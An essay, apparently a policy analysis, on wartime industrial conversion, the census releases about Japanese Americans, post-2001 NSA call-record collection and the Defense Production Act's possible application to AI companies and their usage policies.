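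On June 7, 1940, Knudsen asked Chrysler president K. T. Keller whether his company could build tanks, according to World War Photos' *M2A1 medium tanks during Maneuvers in 1941*. Keller agreed before he had seen one. The Army signed a contract for 1,000 M2A1 tanks on August 15, and the government paid for a new factory outside Detroit that Chrysler would run. Builders broke ground in September and worked through the winter in knee-deep mud. The Army had meanwhile dropped the M2A1 in favor of the M3. According to WW2DB, the plant delivered its first M3 on April 24, 1941, a little over eight months after the contract was signed.

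Producing tanks in large numbers took longer. Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures to start making the M3, and the plant was not fully operational until early 1942. By then the Army wanted the M4 Sherman instead, and Chrysler switched to it that summer. American factories of all kinds built 331 tanks in 1940, about 4,050 in 1941 and 24,997 in 1942. In November 1942 a shortage of steel tracks delayed more than 10,000 tanks.

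### Ford's Willow Run bomber plant

Ford's plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, had the harder job of building the B-24 bomber. The aircraft had 1,225,000 parts, and another company, Consolidated, had designed it for production in much smaller numbers. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, Ford broke ground on April 18, 1941, five weeks after its first contract, which covered only sections of the aircraft. Nine hundred people designed the tooling in shifts around the clock. The plant needed more than 30,000 stamping dies, as many as eight or nine changes of car model would require.

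The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* puts the first Ford-built B-24 within 14 months of groundbreaking at Willow Run. Ford took another two years to reach its promised rate of one bomber an hour. The Henry Ford's *Interior of the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant during Construction, 1941* gives an output of 650 bombers a month by the end of 1944. That figure probably describes capacity, since the Army accepted only about 430 in the plant's best month, August 1944. Willow Run built 8,685 B-24s in all, including some trucked as kits to other factories for assembly.

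Design changes caused much of the delay. Ford's methods depended on making the same thing many times, but the Army kept altering the bomber. The first 372 modifications took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Critics called the plant "Will it Run", according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, and Truman, who visited twice, was unimpressed by this explanation for the delay. Ford eventually limited the disruption by building bombers in blocks. It finished a set number to the old design while it prepared the line for the new one, then made all the pending changes at once.

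### Old machines and new plant

Trucks and jeeps were close enough to cars for the companies to build them in existing factories, where they also made parts for tanks and aircraft. Assembling the large weapons usually required new buildings. By October 1941 the companies had scheduled 62% of their defense work for new government-funded plants and 38% for converted ones. The 38% predates the order to stop building cars, so it probably understates how much of the work existing factories could take on afterward. But new construction remained important. Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* lists the Buick and Dodge plants in Chicago among several new ones in 1944.

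Machine tools were a worse bottleneck than buildings. Ford had to design 8,128 new ones just to make aircraft engines. Most of the country's machine tools came from about 200 small firms, which hesitated to expand because orders might stop. Deliveries took six to twelve months, and contractors often ordered late because they had to settle the main contract first. Some factories hoarded tools that others needed. The government's Defense Plant Corporation reduced the shortage by buying tools in advance and pooling them for contractors. It also financed new factories, including $767 million worth for carmakers.

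### Labor, antitrust and profits

Ford won its first large defense contracts while it was still fighting the union. Reuther wanted the government to make the company obey the Wagner Act, the 1935 law that protects workers' right to organize, but the War Department gave Ford the contracts anyway. Ford signed its first contract with the union in June 1941, after a strike. After Pearl Harbor, union leaders pledged not to strike during the war, and a new War Labor Board settled disputes. Some workers still struck, and in 1943 Congress authorized the president to seize plants where a strike threatened war production. The 1938 law on overtime pay stayed in force.

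Carmakers shared patents and manufacturing secrets through a joint council they set up after Pearl Harbor. Cooperation on this scale might ordinarily have drawn antitrust scrutiny. In March 1942 Roosevelt approved a procedure that let the War and Navy departments have antitrust cases postponed if the cases interfered with production. Congress then extended the time limits for prosecution so that the Justice Department could still bring the cases after the war.

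In 1940 Congress suspended fixed percentage caps on profits from naval ships and military aircraft and taxed excess profits instead. Where costs were uncertain, the War Department often repaid a company's approved expenses and added a fixed fee. Companies could then accept design changes without risking a loss, though critics complained of waste. From 1942 officials could also renegotiate a contract to recover excessive profits, so production could start before anyone knew the right price. The same approach would suit an AI supplier's fees much better than limits on targeting, because revising those limits later would not reverse a strike.

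### The return to civilian cars

Nelson began planning for peace in July 1944, when he proposed letting companies test new civilian models and prepare their tools. The armed services thought this premature, and the official in charge of manpower argued that new civilian jobs in regions with plenty of workers would discourage people from moving to regions that still had shortages. The government agreed to introduce the measures in stages, then suspended Nelson's program after the German offensive in the Ardennes that December. The board revoked most limits on civilian goods soon after Japan surrendered in August 1945.

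Ford had already built its first postwar cars in July. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* dates the general return of car production to October, more than three and a half years after it stopped. The wartime labor settlement did not last much longer. In a December telegram, *Walter Reuther to Eleanor Roosevelt*, Reuther (1945) accused General Motors of refusing to negotiate with 200,000 workers who wanted to keep their wartime take-home pay.

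### What changes when the product is software

A software company can supply another copy of an AI model without dies, presses, alloy steel or thousands of newly trained workers, so the long waits for machine tools and tank tracks have no close equivalent. Running a model takes chips and electricity, and secure data centers may be scarce, but an army can start using an existing model with far less new equipment than Chrysler needed for its first tank.

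Integration and testing remain slow, and security officials must approve the system, as they had to approve Anthropic's Claude for classified networks. Changes are easier to make than they were at Willow Run, but a new version of a model may behave differently on tasks the army has already tested, so the army has to test it again. The army could sensibly follow the example of Ford's blocks by keeping one tested version in service while it examines the next. Users need training in either case.

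A supplier can also be reluctant to take on military work even when its product is software. Carmakers' reluctance caused much of the delay before 1942. Roosevelt's government overcame it by banning civilian car production, since a factory could not build family sedans and bombers on the same line. That reasoning applies poorly to AI because a model can serve the army and the public at once. A ban on civilian sales would free some computing power but otherwise give the army little that it could not get by buying access.

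## Census records in 1942 and telephone records in 2001

Records need even less conversion than software. A security agency that receives a file of names or telephone calls can use it the same day, so the main obstacles are the law and any promise the collector made to the people in the file. The United States set such promises aside after Pearl Harbor, through a public statute that Congress passed in 1942, and again after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, through a secret order that President George W. Bush issued that year.

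### The census promise before the war

The Census Bureau needs truthful answers, which many people would not give if they thought the police or the tax office would see them. In 1910 President Taft therefore promised that the census had nothing to do with army service and that answering could not harm anyone. But the law protected only business data. During the First World War the bureau gave draft boards and the Justice Department information about individual men, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*. The government's lawyers had advised that supplying names and ages for the draft did not appear to harm anyone.

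Congress extended the protection to individuals in 1929. The new law limited census answers to statistical uses, let only sworn census employees see individual returns, and banned any use of the information that would harm the person it described. A year later the attorney general decided that the bureau could not give another federal agency a list of working women in Rochester, New York. In 1940 census takers were instructed to tell people that their answers were strictly confidential, according to the Leventhal Map & Education Center's *Data comes from people*.

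In late 1939, the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer write in *Discussion*, the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed opening individual census returns to their investigators, after the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused FBI requests for access. The census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition, and the administration dropped the idea because it might discourage people from answering the 1940 census. In early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, took up the proposal within days. The Senate passed a version that August, but a House committee held it up.

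### Counting Japanese Americans block by block

Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, the Census Bureau began compiling figures on Japanese Americans from the 1940 census. In February 1942, President Roosevelt authorized the Army to exclude people from military areas. The Army then removed about 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and sent them to camps.

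The bureau lent the Army a statistician, Calvert Dedrick, who went to California and obtained a duplicate set of punch cards, on which holes recorded people's answers. Machines could quickly sort the cards and count the Japanese Americans in each neighborhood and even each city block. The counts included no names, but the Army learned from them where to look and how many people to expect. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the bureau from 1998, made the same point in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. A government report on the removal called the 1940 census the most important single source of information for the removal.

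The 1929 law still protected individual returns, but on March 21, 1942, Capt telegraphed Dedrick to use whatever information he had as the war effort required, without being "hampered by old Bureau habits". Anderson and Seltzer call such block counts "meso data", meaning figures for areas small enough that officials can use them to target a group. The rule on individual returns did not cover these counts, but they are much harder to reconcile with the ban on using answers to people's detriment. The bureau's own history does not settle whether anyone broke the law.

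Not everyone in the government thought the removal was necessary. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, whose agency had wanted the census returns, argued that nobody had made the security case for a mass evacuation. A federal commission agreed in the 1980s and blamed the removal on race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

### The repeal and the list of 79 names

Capt also wanted the power to release individual returns. He first proposed an executive order, but that failed. The budget director then refused to include a repeal in the administration's war powers bill. On February 4, 1942, Capt had the proposal sent to the House Judiciary Committee as an amendment. The New York Times reported that agencies wanted the data partly to find Japanese Americans who had evaded removal.

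The amendment became section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, approved on March 27, 1942, less than four months after Pearl Harbor. It allowed any agency head to make a written request for any Commerce Department record "for use in connection with the conduct of the war", and the secretary of commerce could release it despite any other law. The executive order that set out the procedure was dated May 9, according to Anderson and Seltzer's *Statistical Confidentiality and Human Rights*.

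Most of the requests that Anderson and Seltzer have found concerned companies. In *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2009), they count at least 31 by the end of July 1942, 26 of them from the War Production Board. The procedure soon loosened. In February 1943 the Treasury asked for shops' addresses so that it could mail them war bond posters. The Commerce Department pointed out that the treasury secretary had to sign the request, but sent the lists without waiting for his letter, which arrived almost three weeks later.

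On August 4, 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Census Bureau supplied the list within seven days, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* (2007). The Honolulu Advertiser reported that it also included each person's address, age, sex, citizenship and occupation.

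The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, wanted the list for an investigation into threats against Roosevelt. A Japanese American man on his way to a camp had reportedly said that people should have the "guts" to kill the president. He had made the remark 17 months earlier and was by then in a hospital with schizophrenia. Seltzer thinks the quick reply suggests that such releases were routine and had happened before. That is plausible, but the documents show no similar list for any other part of the country.

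### How the evidence came to light

From the 1960 census onward, the Census Bureau told the public the opposite, claiming in its publicity that it had refused in 1942 to give the War Department the names of Japanese Americans. Okamura described this publicity to a federal commission in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*. A bureau publication repeated the story as late as 1988.

Anderson and Seltzer presented their evidence about the block counts in March 2000. That month, Prewitt apologized on behalf of the bureau and admitted that some of its documents had made it look as if it had protected Japanese Americans' rights. He left open whether it had shared individual records because the evidence was unclear.

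The bureau had no record of releasing the Washington list. But requests between departments passed through the Commerce Department's chief clerk, so the two researchers searched that office's files at the National Archives. They found Morgenthau's request and memos about the reply, marked with the initials "JC", which they identified as Capt's. They published the documents in March 2007, almost 64 years after the release. Prewitt called the evidence convincing. A bureau spokeswoman replied that the release had been legal and protections were now far stronger. According to Fordham University, the researchers also wanted the bureau to disavow its denials.

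In *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009), Louis Kincannon, the bureau's director from 2002 to 2008, objected to any suggestion of a cover-up. He described the old archives as incomplete and poorly organized, and pointed out that they contained lists from December 1942 recording releases of individual data. The presence of these lists weakens the charge that officials hid the evidence, but it also means the bureau held papers that contradicted its publicity.

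Congress let section 1402 lapse at the end of March 1947, and the 1929 rule applied again. When a military procurement board asked for factory returns later that year, the government decided that the bureau would need each respondent's consent to release them. But Congress did not remove most of the remaining legal authority to release individual answers until 1976, as Anderson (2022) notes in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*. Small-area counts have stayed easier to obtain. After the September 11 attacks, the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans, some broken down by postal code. The bureau said the figures were already public.

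### The secret authorization of October 2001

Telephone companies keep records of calls to bill their customers. Since 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has generally required the government to get an order from a special secret court before intercepting communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Other statutes restrict what a company may hand over on its own initiative.

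The fullest account of what happened after September 11 is the *NSA IG Report* (2009), a classified draft by the Office of the Inspector General at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the draft, which was published on June 27, 2013, according to the ACLU's *Draft NSA IG Report* (2013).

Two companies contacted the NSA within weeks of the September 11 attacks to ask how they could help. One had noticed odd patterns in domestic calls around the time of the attacks and offered its records. The NSA had no authority to take them and suggested the company try the FBI. Vice President Cheney wanted to know whether the agency could do more, and its director, Michael Hayden, replied that it could not under existing law. The NSA considered FISA orders too slow, since an ordinary one took four to six weeks to produce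 data and an emergency one took a day or more.

Bush signed a new authorization on October 4, 2001. Cheney's counsel, David Addington, had drafted it without the NSA's lawyers. The agency could now collect the content of calls and emails without a court order if there was probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in terrorism. It could also collect metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and for how long. Telephone content began arriving 25 days after the attacks, on October 6, and metadata followed as early as November. To store the data, the NSA got a supplier to divert fifty servers meant for other customers, and they arrived under police escort.

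The NSA used the metadata for contact chaining. An analyst started with a suspect's number, listed every number that had been in contact with it, and then listed the contacts of those numbers. Each step is a "hop", and analysts typically went two hops out. If every number had 40 contacts, two hops would reach about 1,600 numbers, nearly all belonging to people with no link to terrorism. In 1999 the agency had proposed a version that would have hidden American numbers from its analysts. The Justice Department rejected even that version because it counted as electronic surveillance under FISA.

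Hayden told his staff that they would do what the authorization allowed and "not one electron or photon more". Supervisors had to check that each request for chaining had a link to terrorism, and intercepting an American target's communications required formal approval. But most operational staff could not read the authorization, which an internal investigation found was a main cause of two early violations. The White House refused to show the NSA's general counsel and inspector general the Justice Department opinion that declared the program legal.

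Hayden briefed four congressional leaders that October and the chief judge of the FISA court the following January. He later recalled that no member of Congress told him to stop. But the members had limited ability to judge the program. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate it because secrecy prevented him from consulting staff or lawyers.

### What the companies were asked, and Qwest's refusal

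NSA staff began approaching three large telephone companies on October 8, and all three agreed within days. Together they gave the agency access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. All three supplied the content of calls, and two also supplied call records. In letters to the companies, Hayden said that the president had authorized the program and that the attorney general considered it legal. By the end of 2006 the NSA had sent 147 such letters to five companies.

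NSA staff told companies that participation was voluntary, and some stayed out. One internet provider asked for a letter from the attorney general and eventually declined because it feared lawsuits. At another company, the general counsel wanted an outside lawyer's opinion, and the NSA withdrew its request rather than tell one more person about the secret program. In 2003 one of the three large telephone companies, also worried about liability, asked for a written legal opinion and an order to comply. The attorney general sent a letter containing both, so the company's participation was no longer clearly voluntary.

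Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, is the best known of the companies that refused. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said through his lawyer in 2006 that the government had asked for customers' call records in the fall of 2001, and that he refused when he learned it had no warrant and did not want to seek one. The NSA draft names no companies, but its "Company E" is probably Qwest, because the agency wanted that company's call records for security at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, where Qwest provided the telephone service. The draft says the chief executive agreed in February 2002, but the general counsel decided against it after talks that continued into 2003. The accounts differ on who refused and when, but in both of them the company did not take part.

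Nacchio also claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by denying it contracts. He made this claim, which remains unproven, while defending himself against insider trading charges. A jury convicted him in 2007.

### From the Justice Department's objection to immunity

In early 2004 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Justice Department office that issues legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded that parts of the program had no sound legal basis. While Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve the next renewal. White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside on March 10, and he refused too. Bush renewed the program the next day anyway, with the approval of his own counsel, Alberto Gonzales.

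The NSA's next letters to the companies named Gonzales's office in place of the attorney general. According to the Inspectors General (2009), Gonzales later told investigators that it was important for the companies to know the attorney general had approved. The change therefore mattered to companies worried about lawsuits.

Comey and other senior officials, including the FBI director, prepared to resign. According to emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013), Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk on March 19, and the NSA stopped a week later. But the government immediately looked for another legal basis, and in July the FISA court approved the collection under a different statute. The Justice Department's refusal had stopped this collection for less than four months. The NSA kept collecting telephone records in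 bulk throughout, at first on the president's authority and from May 2006 under FISA court orders.

In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA had been intercepting calls and emails without warrants. Julian Sanchez credits the story with starting the modern debate over NSA surveillance. Customers filed about forty lawsuits against the telephone companies. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act. It required courts to dismiss such a case if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request stating that the president had authorized the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful. The act did not require that person to be the attorney general, so it also covered the letters that relied on Gonzales. A federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009.

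Supporters of immunity argued that companies should not be held liable for trusting the government's assurances after an attack, and that without immunity they would refuse to help next time. But fear of liability was the main reason companies gave for staying out or demanding better legal cover, and a company that expects Congress to grant it immunity has less reason to do either.

The same act required the investigation that produced the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the Presidents Surveillance Program* (2009). According to a New York Times summary quoted in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Nancy Pelosi's office, the investigation found too little legal review at the start and no clear evidence that the program was effective. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) acknowledged that the government released a partly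 declassified version of the full report only after the New York Times sued.

### What the telephone records achieved

Newspapers reported the collection of call records in 2006, but the government confirmed it only in June 2013, after Snowden leaked a court order to Verizon. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published its review of the program as it had operated under court orders. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case over seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without the records.

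Three of the board's five members also concluded that the program had no sound legal basis. The two dissenters argued that the program should not be judged only by the number of plots it had stopped, since records can also show that a suspect has no accomplices in the country. That is useful, but investigators could usually learn this by asking the companies for only that suspect's records.

Congress adopted roughly that approach in the USA Freedom Act of June 2015. The companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order based on a specific number or other identifier to obtain records of calls within two hops of it. The new system also produced little. The NSA had abandoned it by 2019, after companies sent records the agency had no right to receive. The legal authority lapsed in 2020.

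### How the safeguards failed

| Safeguard | What happened | How long the use stayed hidden | What restored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of individual census returns | Repealed for war purposes, March 1942 | The law was public; the 1943 list came out after almost 64 years | Congress let the repeal lapse in 1947 |
| Ban on using census answers to people's detriment | Evaded through block counts, 1942 | Known in outline; the bureau apologized after 58 years | Partly restored by later limits on small-area data |
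| Court order to intercept calls and emails | Evaded, October 2001 | About four years | Court orders from January 2007, then a looser statute in 2008 |
| Limits on collecting call records | Evaded from 2001, then narrowed by the FISA court in 2006 | Over four years until press reports, over eleven until official confirmation | The USA Freedom Act of 2015 |
| Customers' right to sue the companies | Repealed retroactively for this program, 2008 | Congress acted in public | Nothing |

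In both cases a security agency had asked for the access before the crisis and been refused (the FBI in 1939 and the NSA in 1999). This fits Higgs's account of crisis opportunism, in which officials use an emergency to obtain powers they already wanted. A government can therefore partly predict which safeguards will come under pressure by looking at the requests it has recently refused.

The census releases were kept from the public even though the statute allowing them was public. The statute put Congress in charge of ending the releases, and the protection came back in 1947 although almost nobody knew about the Washington list. Bush's authorization also had an expiry date, at first 30 days away, but he could renew it himself and did so until January 2007. Ackerman's argument for making emergency powers expire therefore holds only if someone other than the official who uses the powers decides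 whether to renew them.

People inside the institutions could slow the process. Austin protected the census returns until the administration replaced him, and Comey and Goldsmith forced a change by threatening to resign. A company's refusal protected only its own customers, since the NSA could get most international calls from the three companies that agreed.

### Why AI raises the stakes

The NSA in 2001 could collect far more than its staff could read. Its new metadata center began with 20 people working in three shifts, and in more than five years the agency issued only 490 reports based on the content it intercepted. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues in *AI and Mass Spying* (2023) that this shortage of labor has protected people. Computers have long made it easy to record whom everyone calls and where they go, but a person still had to listen to understand what they said. A language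 model can summarize millions of conversations and answer questions about them.

Experiments support the concern. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models real Reddit users' public comments and asked them to infer details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The models tested are now more than three years old. Anthropic has made a similar argument in objecting to the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

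This kind of inference could also get around the legal protection of names. In 1942 the Army had counts for each block but still had to find the people. An agency with a capable model might infer a list of names from shopping records, social media posts and location data, without asking the Census Bureau. Prewitt said in 2007 that credit card companies and electronic tollbooths already held better surveillance data than the census. American agencies can buy much of this kind of commercial data without a warrant.

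Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), a Washington Post article, that a machine cannot invade privacy because it is not sentient. He added that sorting by computer keeps people from seeing most private data. A well-designed system could show an analyst fewer innocent people's messages than a manual search would. But the argument is strongest for software that discards irrelevant data. A language model can also write a profile of each person it examines, and an official learns more from reading that profile than from reading most of the original messages.

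A different objection is that such systems would find few terrorists. Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that attacks are too rare to provide reliable patterns. If 100 people in a population of 300 million were planning attacks, a system that detected 99 of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 300,000 people, more than 99.9% of them innocent. Better models would lower the error rate, but a government frightened by an attack might act on the list before anyone had measured that rate.

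## The Defense Production Act, from steel mills to AI models

A company that willfully refuses a valid order under the Defense Production Act commits a crime, whereas telephone companies could decline to help the NSA in 2001, and a few did. Congress wrote the act for steel, copper and machine parts, and no court has decided whether it applies to an AI company's usage policy or how the company trains its model.

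### A law for the Korean War

North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, and President Truman signed the Defense Production Act on September 8. Its seven titles revived many of the economic controls of the Second World War. Besides the powers that survive today, the act let the government requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and restrict consumer and real estate loans, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress let those four powers expire in 1953 and renewed only Titles I, III and VII.

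Title I lets the government require companies to accept its contracts and give its orders priority, and lets it allocate resources. Title III lets it support producers financially, for example through loans and purchase commitments. Title VII contains the definitions, the power to gather information and the rules for voluntary agreements between companies. During the Korean War, the government used Title I to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

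Presidents can use the act well outside wartime because Congress has repeatedly widened the law's definition of national defense. The term now covers energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### The steel seizure of 1952

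The best-known court case on industrial mobilization arose when Truman chose not to use the act. In early 1952 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. A government wage board recommended a raise, but the companies would not pay it without a larger price increase than officials would allow. The union called a strike for April 9. Truman feared that a stoppage would cut the supply of ammunition to Korea, and on the evening of April 8 he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers continued to run the mills for the government.

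Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, although he could have tried three statutes. The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition title, but taking a plant under it required condemnation proceedings in court, which the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The 1948 military draft law let the president seize a plant that had failed to fill a government order, but the government would first have had to place such orders. The Taft–Hartley labor law of 1947, passed over Truman's veto, provided for an 80-day injunction against the strike, but the union had already postponed its strike for longer than that at his request.

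A federal judge ruled against Truman on April 29. On June 2, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take private property to keep a labor dispute from halting production. Black also pointed out that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving the president the power to seize property in labor disputes. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

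Later courts have mostly followed Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories. The president's authority is greatest when he acts with the express or implied approval of Congress. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress, because he can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus those of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category.

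If an order to an AI company clearly fits Title I, it would fall into Jackson's first category. But a president who seized a model's weights, as Truman seized the mills, could not cite the requisition title, which expired in 1953, and a court might take that expiry as a sign that Congress did not want presidents to have the power to seize property.

### What Title I lets the president order

Title 50 of the United States Code, section 4511(a), allows the president to require that contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over any others. To secure that priority, he may "require acceptance and performance" of these contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way and on whatever conditions he believes defense requires. The section excludes employment contracts,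 so he cannot use it to draft a company's engineers.

Agencies use the first power by giving an order one of two ratings. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, companies must fill a "DO" order before any unrated one, and a "DX" order before both. If a chip maker has promised its next thousand processors to a bank and then receives a DO order for them from the Air Force, the bank must wait, and the act protects the chip maker if the bank sues.

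Section 700.13 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out when a company must or may reject a rated order. It must reject an order that it cannot fill by the date requested, and then offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject one that would delay an earlier order of equal or higher rating. It may refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which might cover an AI model that only the developer's staff have used. The company normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, though agencies can set much shorter limits in an emergency.

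The optional grounds for refusing an order apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". This safeguard therefore depends partly on the government placing the order, because the Commerce Department can remove it in a particular case. The company would then have to base its objection on the statute itself.

Legal scholars disagree about how much presidents have used allocation. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that no administration had used it since the end of the Cold War, whereas Rozenshtein says both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Rozenshtein is right about the Trump administration at least, because in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued an allocation order to keep certain masks and gloves in the country. But that order, much like the copper quotas of the 1950s, controlled where scarce goods went,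 so it offers little guidance on what conditions the government could attach to a service it wants for itself.

### General Motors and the ventilators

The pandemic also brought the most famous modern use of the priority power. President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. General Motors soon began planning with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator company near Seattle, to build Ventec's machines at a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. On March 27 the two companies announced they would go ahead. The same day, Trump accused GM of "wasting time" and told his health secretary to use the act to make the company accept and prioritize a contract.

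The Department of Health and Human Services announced the contract on April 8. GM would supply 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million, with 6,132 due by June 1 and the rest by the end of August. The first machines left for hospitals near Chicago on April 17, five weeks after the emergency declaration and three after Trump's order. GM and Ventec completed the contract on schedule, around the end of August. By then, hospitals needed far fewer ventilators than officials had feared in March.

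GM needed weeks, compared with Ford's years at Willow Run, mainly because it copied a small machine that another company had already designed and tested, and because the pandemic had idled its plants. The order probably contributed less. GM had found a partner, a factory and suppliers before Trump signed it, so the rating mostly helped GM get parts ahead of other buyers and pressed both sides to settle the price.

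The GM case is a weak precedent for forcing a company to make something new. GM had never sold ventilators and could have cited this as a reason to refuse the order, but it wanted the contract, so no court had to decide whether that reason was valid. The Institute for Law & AI reads the pandemic as evidence of restraint, because even in a severe emergency agencies used priority orders for their traditional purpose of getting more of a specified product.

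### Subsidies

Title III lets the government pay companies to do what it could order them to do under Title I. In April 2020, for example, the Pentagon awarded $133 million to produce N95 masks. In 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company, under the same title. President Trump has also used the act for munitions, sending Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a finding about limited production capacity and supply chains on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. In October his administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

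The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could use Title III to pay for domestic chip production or to guarantee purchases of data for military machine learning. The government could attach conditions to the money. Companies can refuse a subsidy, so this approach raises few of the legal problems of compulsion, but it gives the government little leverage over a company with plenty of investors.

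### Making AI developers report

Title VII was the first part of the act that a president applied to AI models. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the models' weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Commerce had begun requiring the reports by the end of January 2024.

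The order relied mainly on section 705, which lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means. The Commerce Department had mostly used it for one-time surveys of single industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. The order's requirement for continuous reporting was new. Critics said that the act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found those objections legally doubtful but considered such aggressive use in peacetime unusual. It noted that President George H. W. Bush, when he renewed the act in 1992, had warned that using section 705 in peacetime would intrude into the lives of business owners and employees.

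Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, before any company had challenged the reporting rule in court. As Rozenshtein notes, the order set a precedent that makes it hard for AI companies to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all, but requiring companies to report to the government is very different from requiring them to supply it.

It is also unclear whether a power to collect information extends to the model itself. In May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system for new models, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any part of the act. They described Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest of it. They preferred voluntary testing before release, which the leading laboratories already allowed. Trump nevertheless said in September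 that the act and other existing laws already let the government deal with threats from AI, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026).

Section 708, in the same title, may be more useful in a crisis. It lets companies make agreements that the president approves, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits for carrying those agreements out. Car companies got comparable relief in 1942 by having prosecutions postponed. AI laboratories could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities or agree on common safety standards. They could also agree on common terms for military customers, but that would make it harder for the Pentagon to play suppliers off against each other, so a president would be unlikely to approve.

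### Faster access to the existing model

If the Pentagon wanted immediate use of an AI company's existing model in a crisis, ahead of commercial customers, the act's priority power would cover the request almost exactly. Rozenshtein calls this power the act's workhorse and points out that defense agencies already use it for software and information technology services. A company short of computing power would answer the military's queries before those of its other customers. The government could also seek priority at the cloud companies whose data centers run the model.

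The company would have only practical objections. It might be unable to meet the date, or, if it had never run its model on classified computers, it could argue that secure hosting is a service it does not perform.

A priority order has a different drawback, because the government buys the product on the seller's usual terms. The army in the earlier example would get faster answers from the supermarkets' delivery planner, but the ban on "weapons-related" work would still apply. Priority helps when the government would otherwise be waiting in a queue, but when Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, the obstacle was the company's usage policy.

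### The same model without its usage policy

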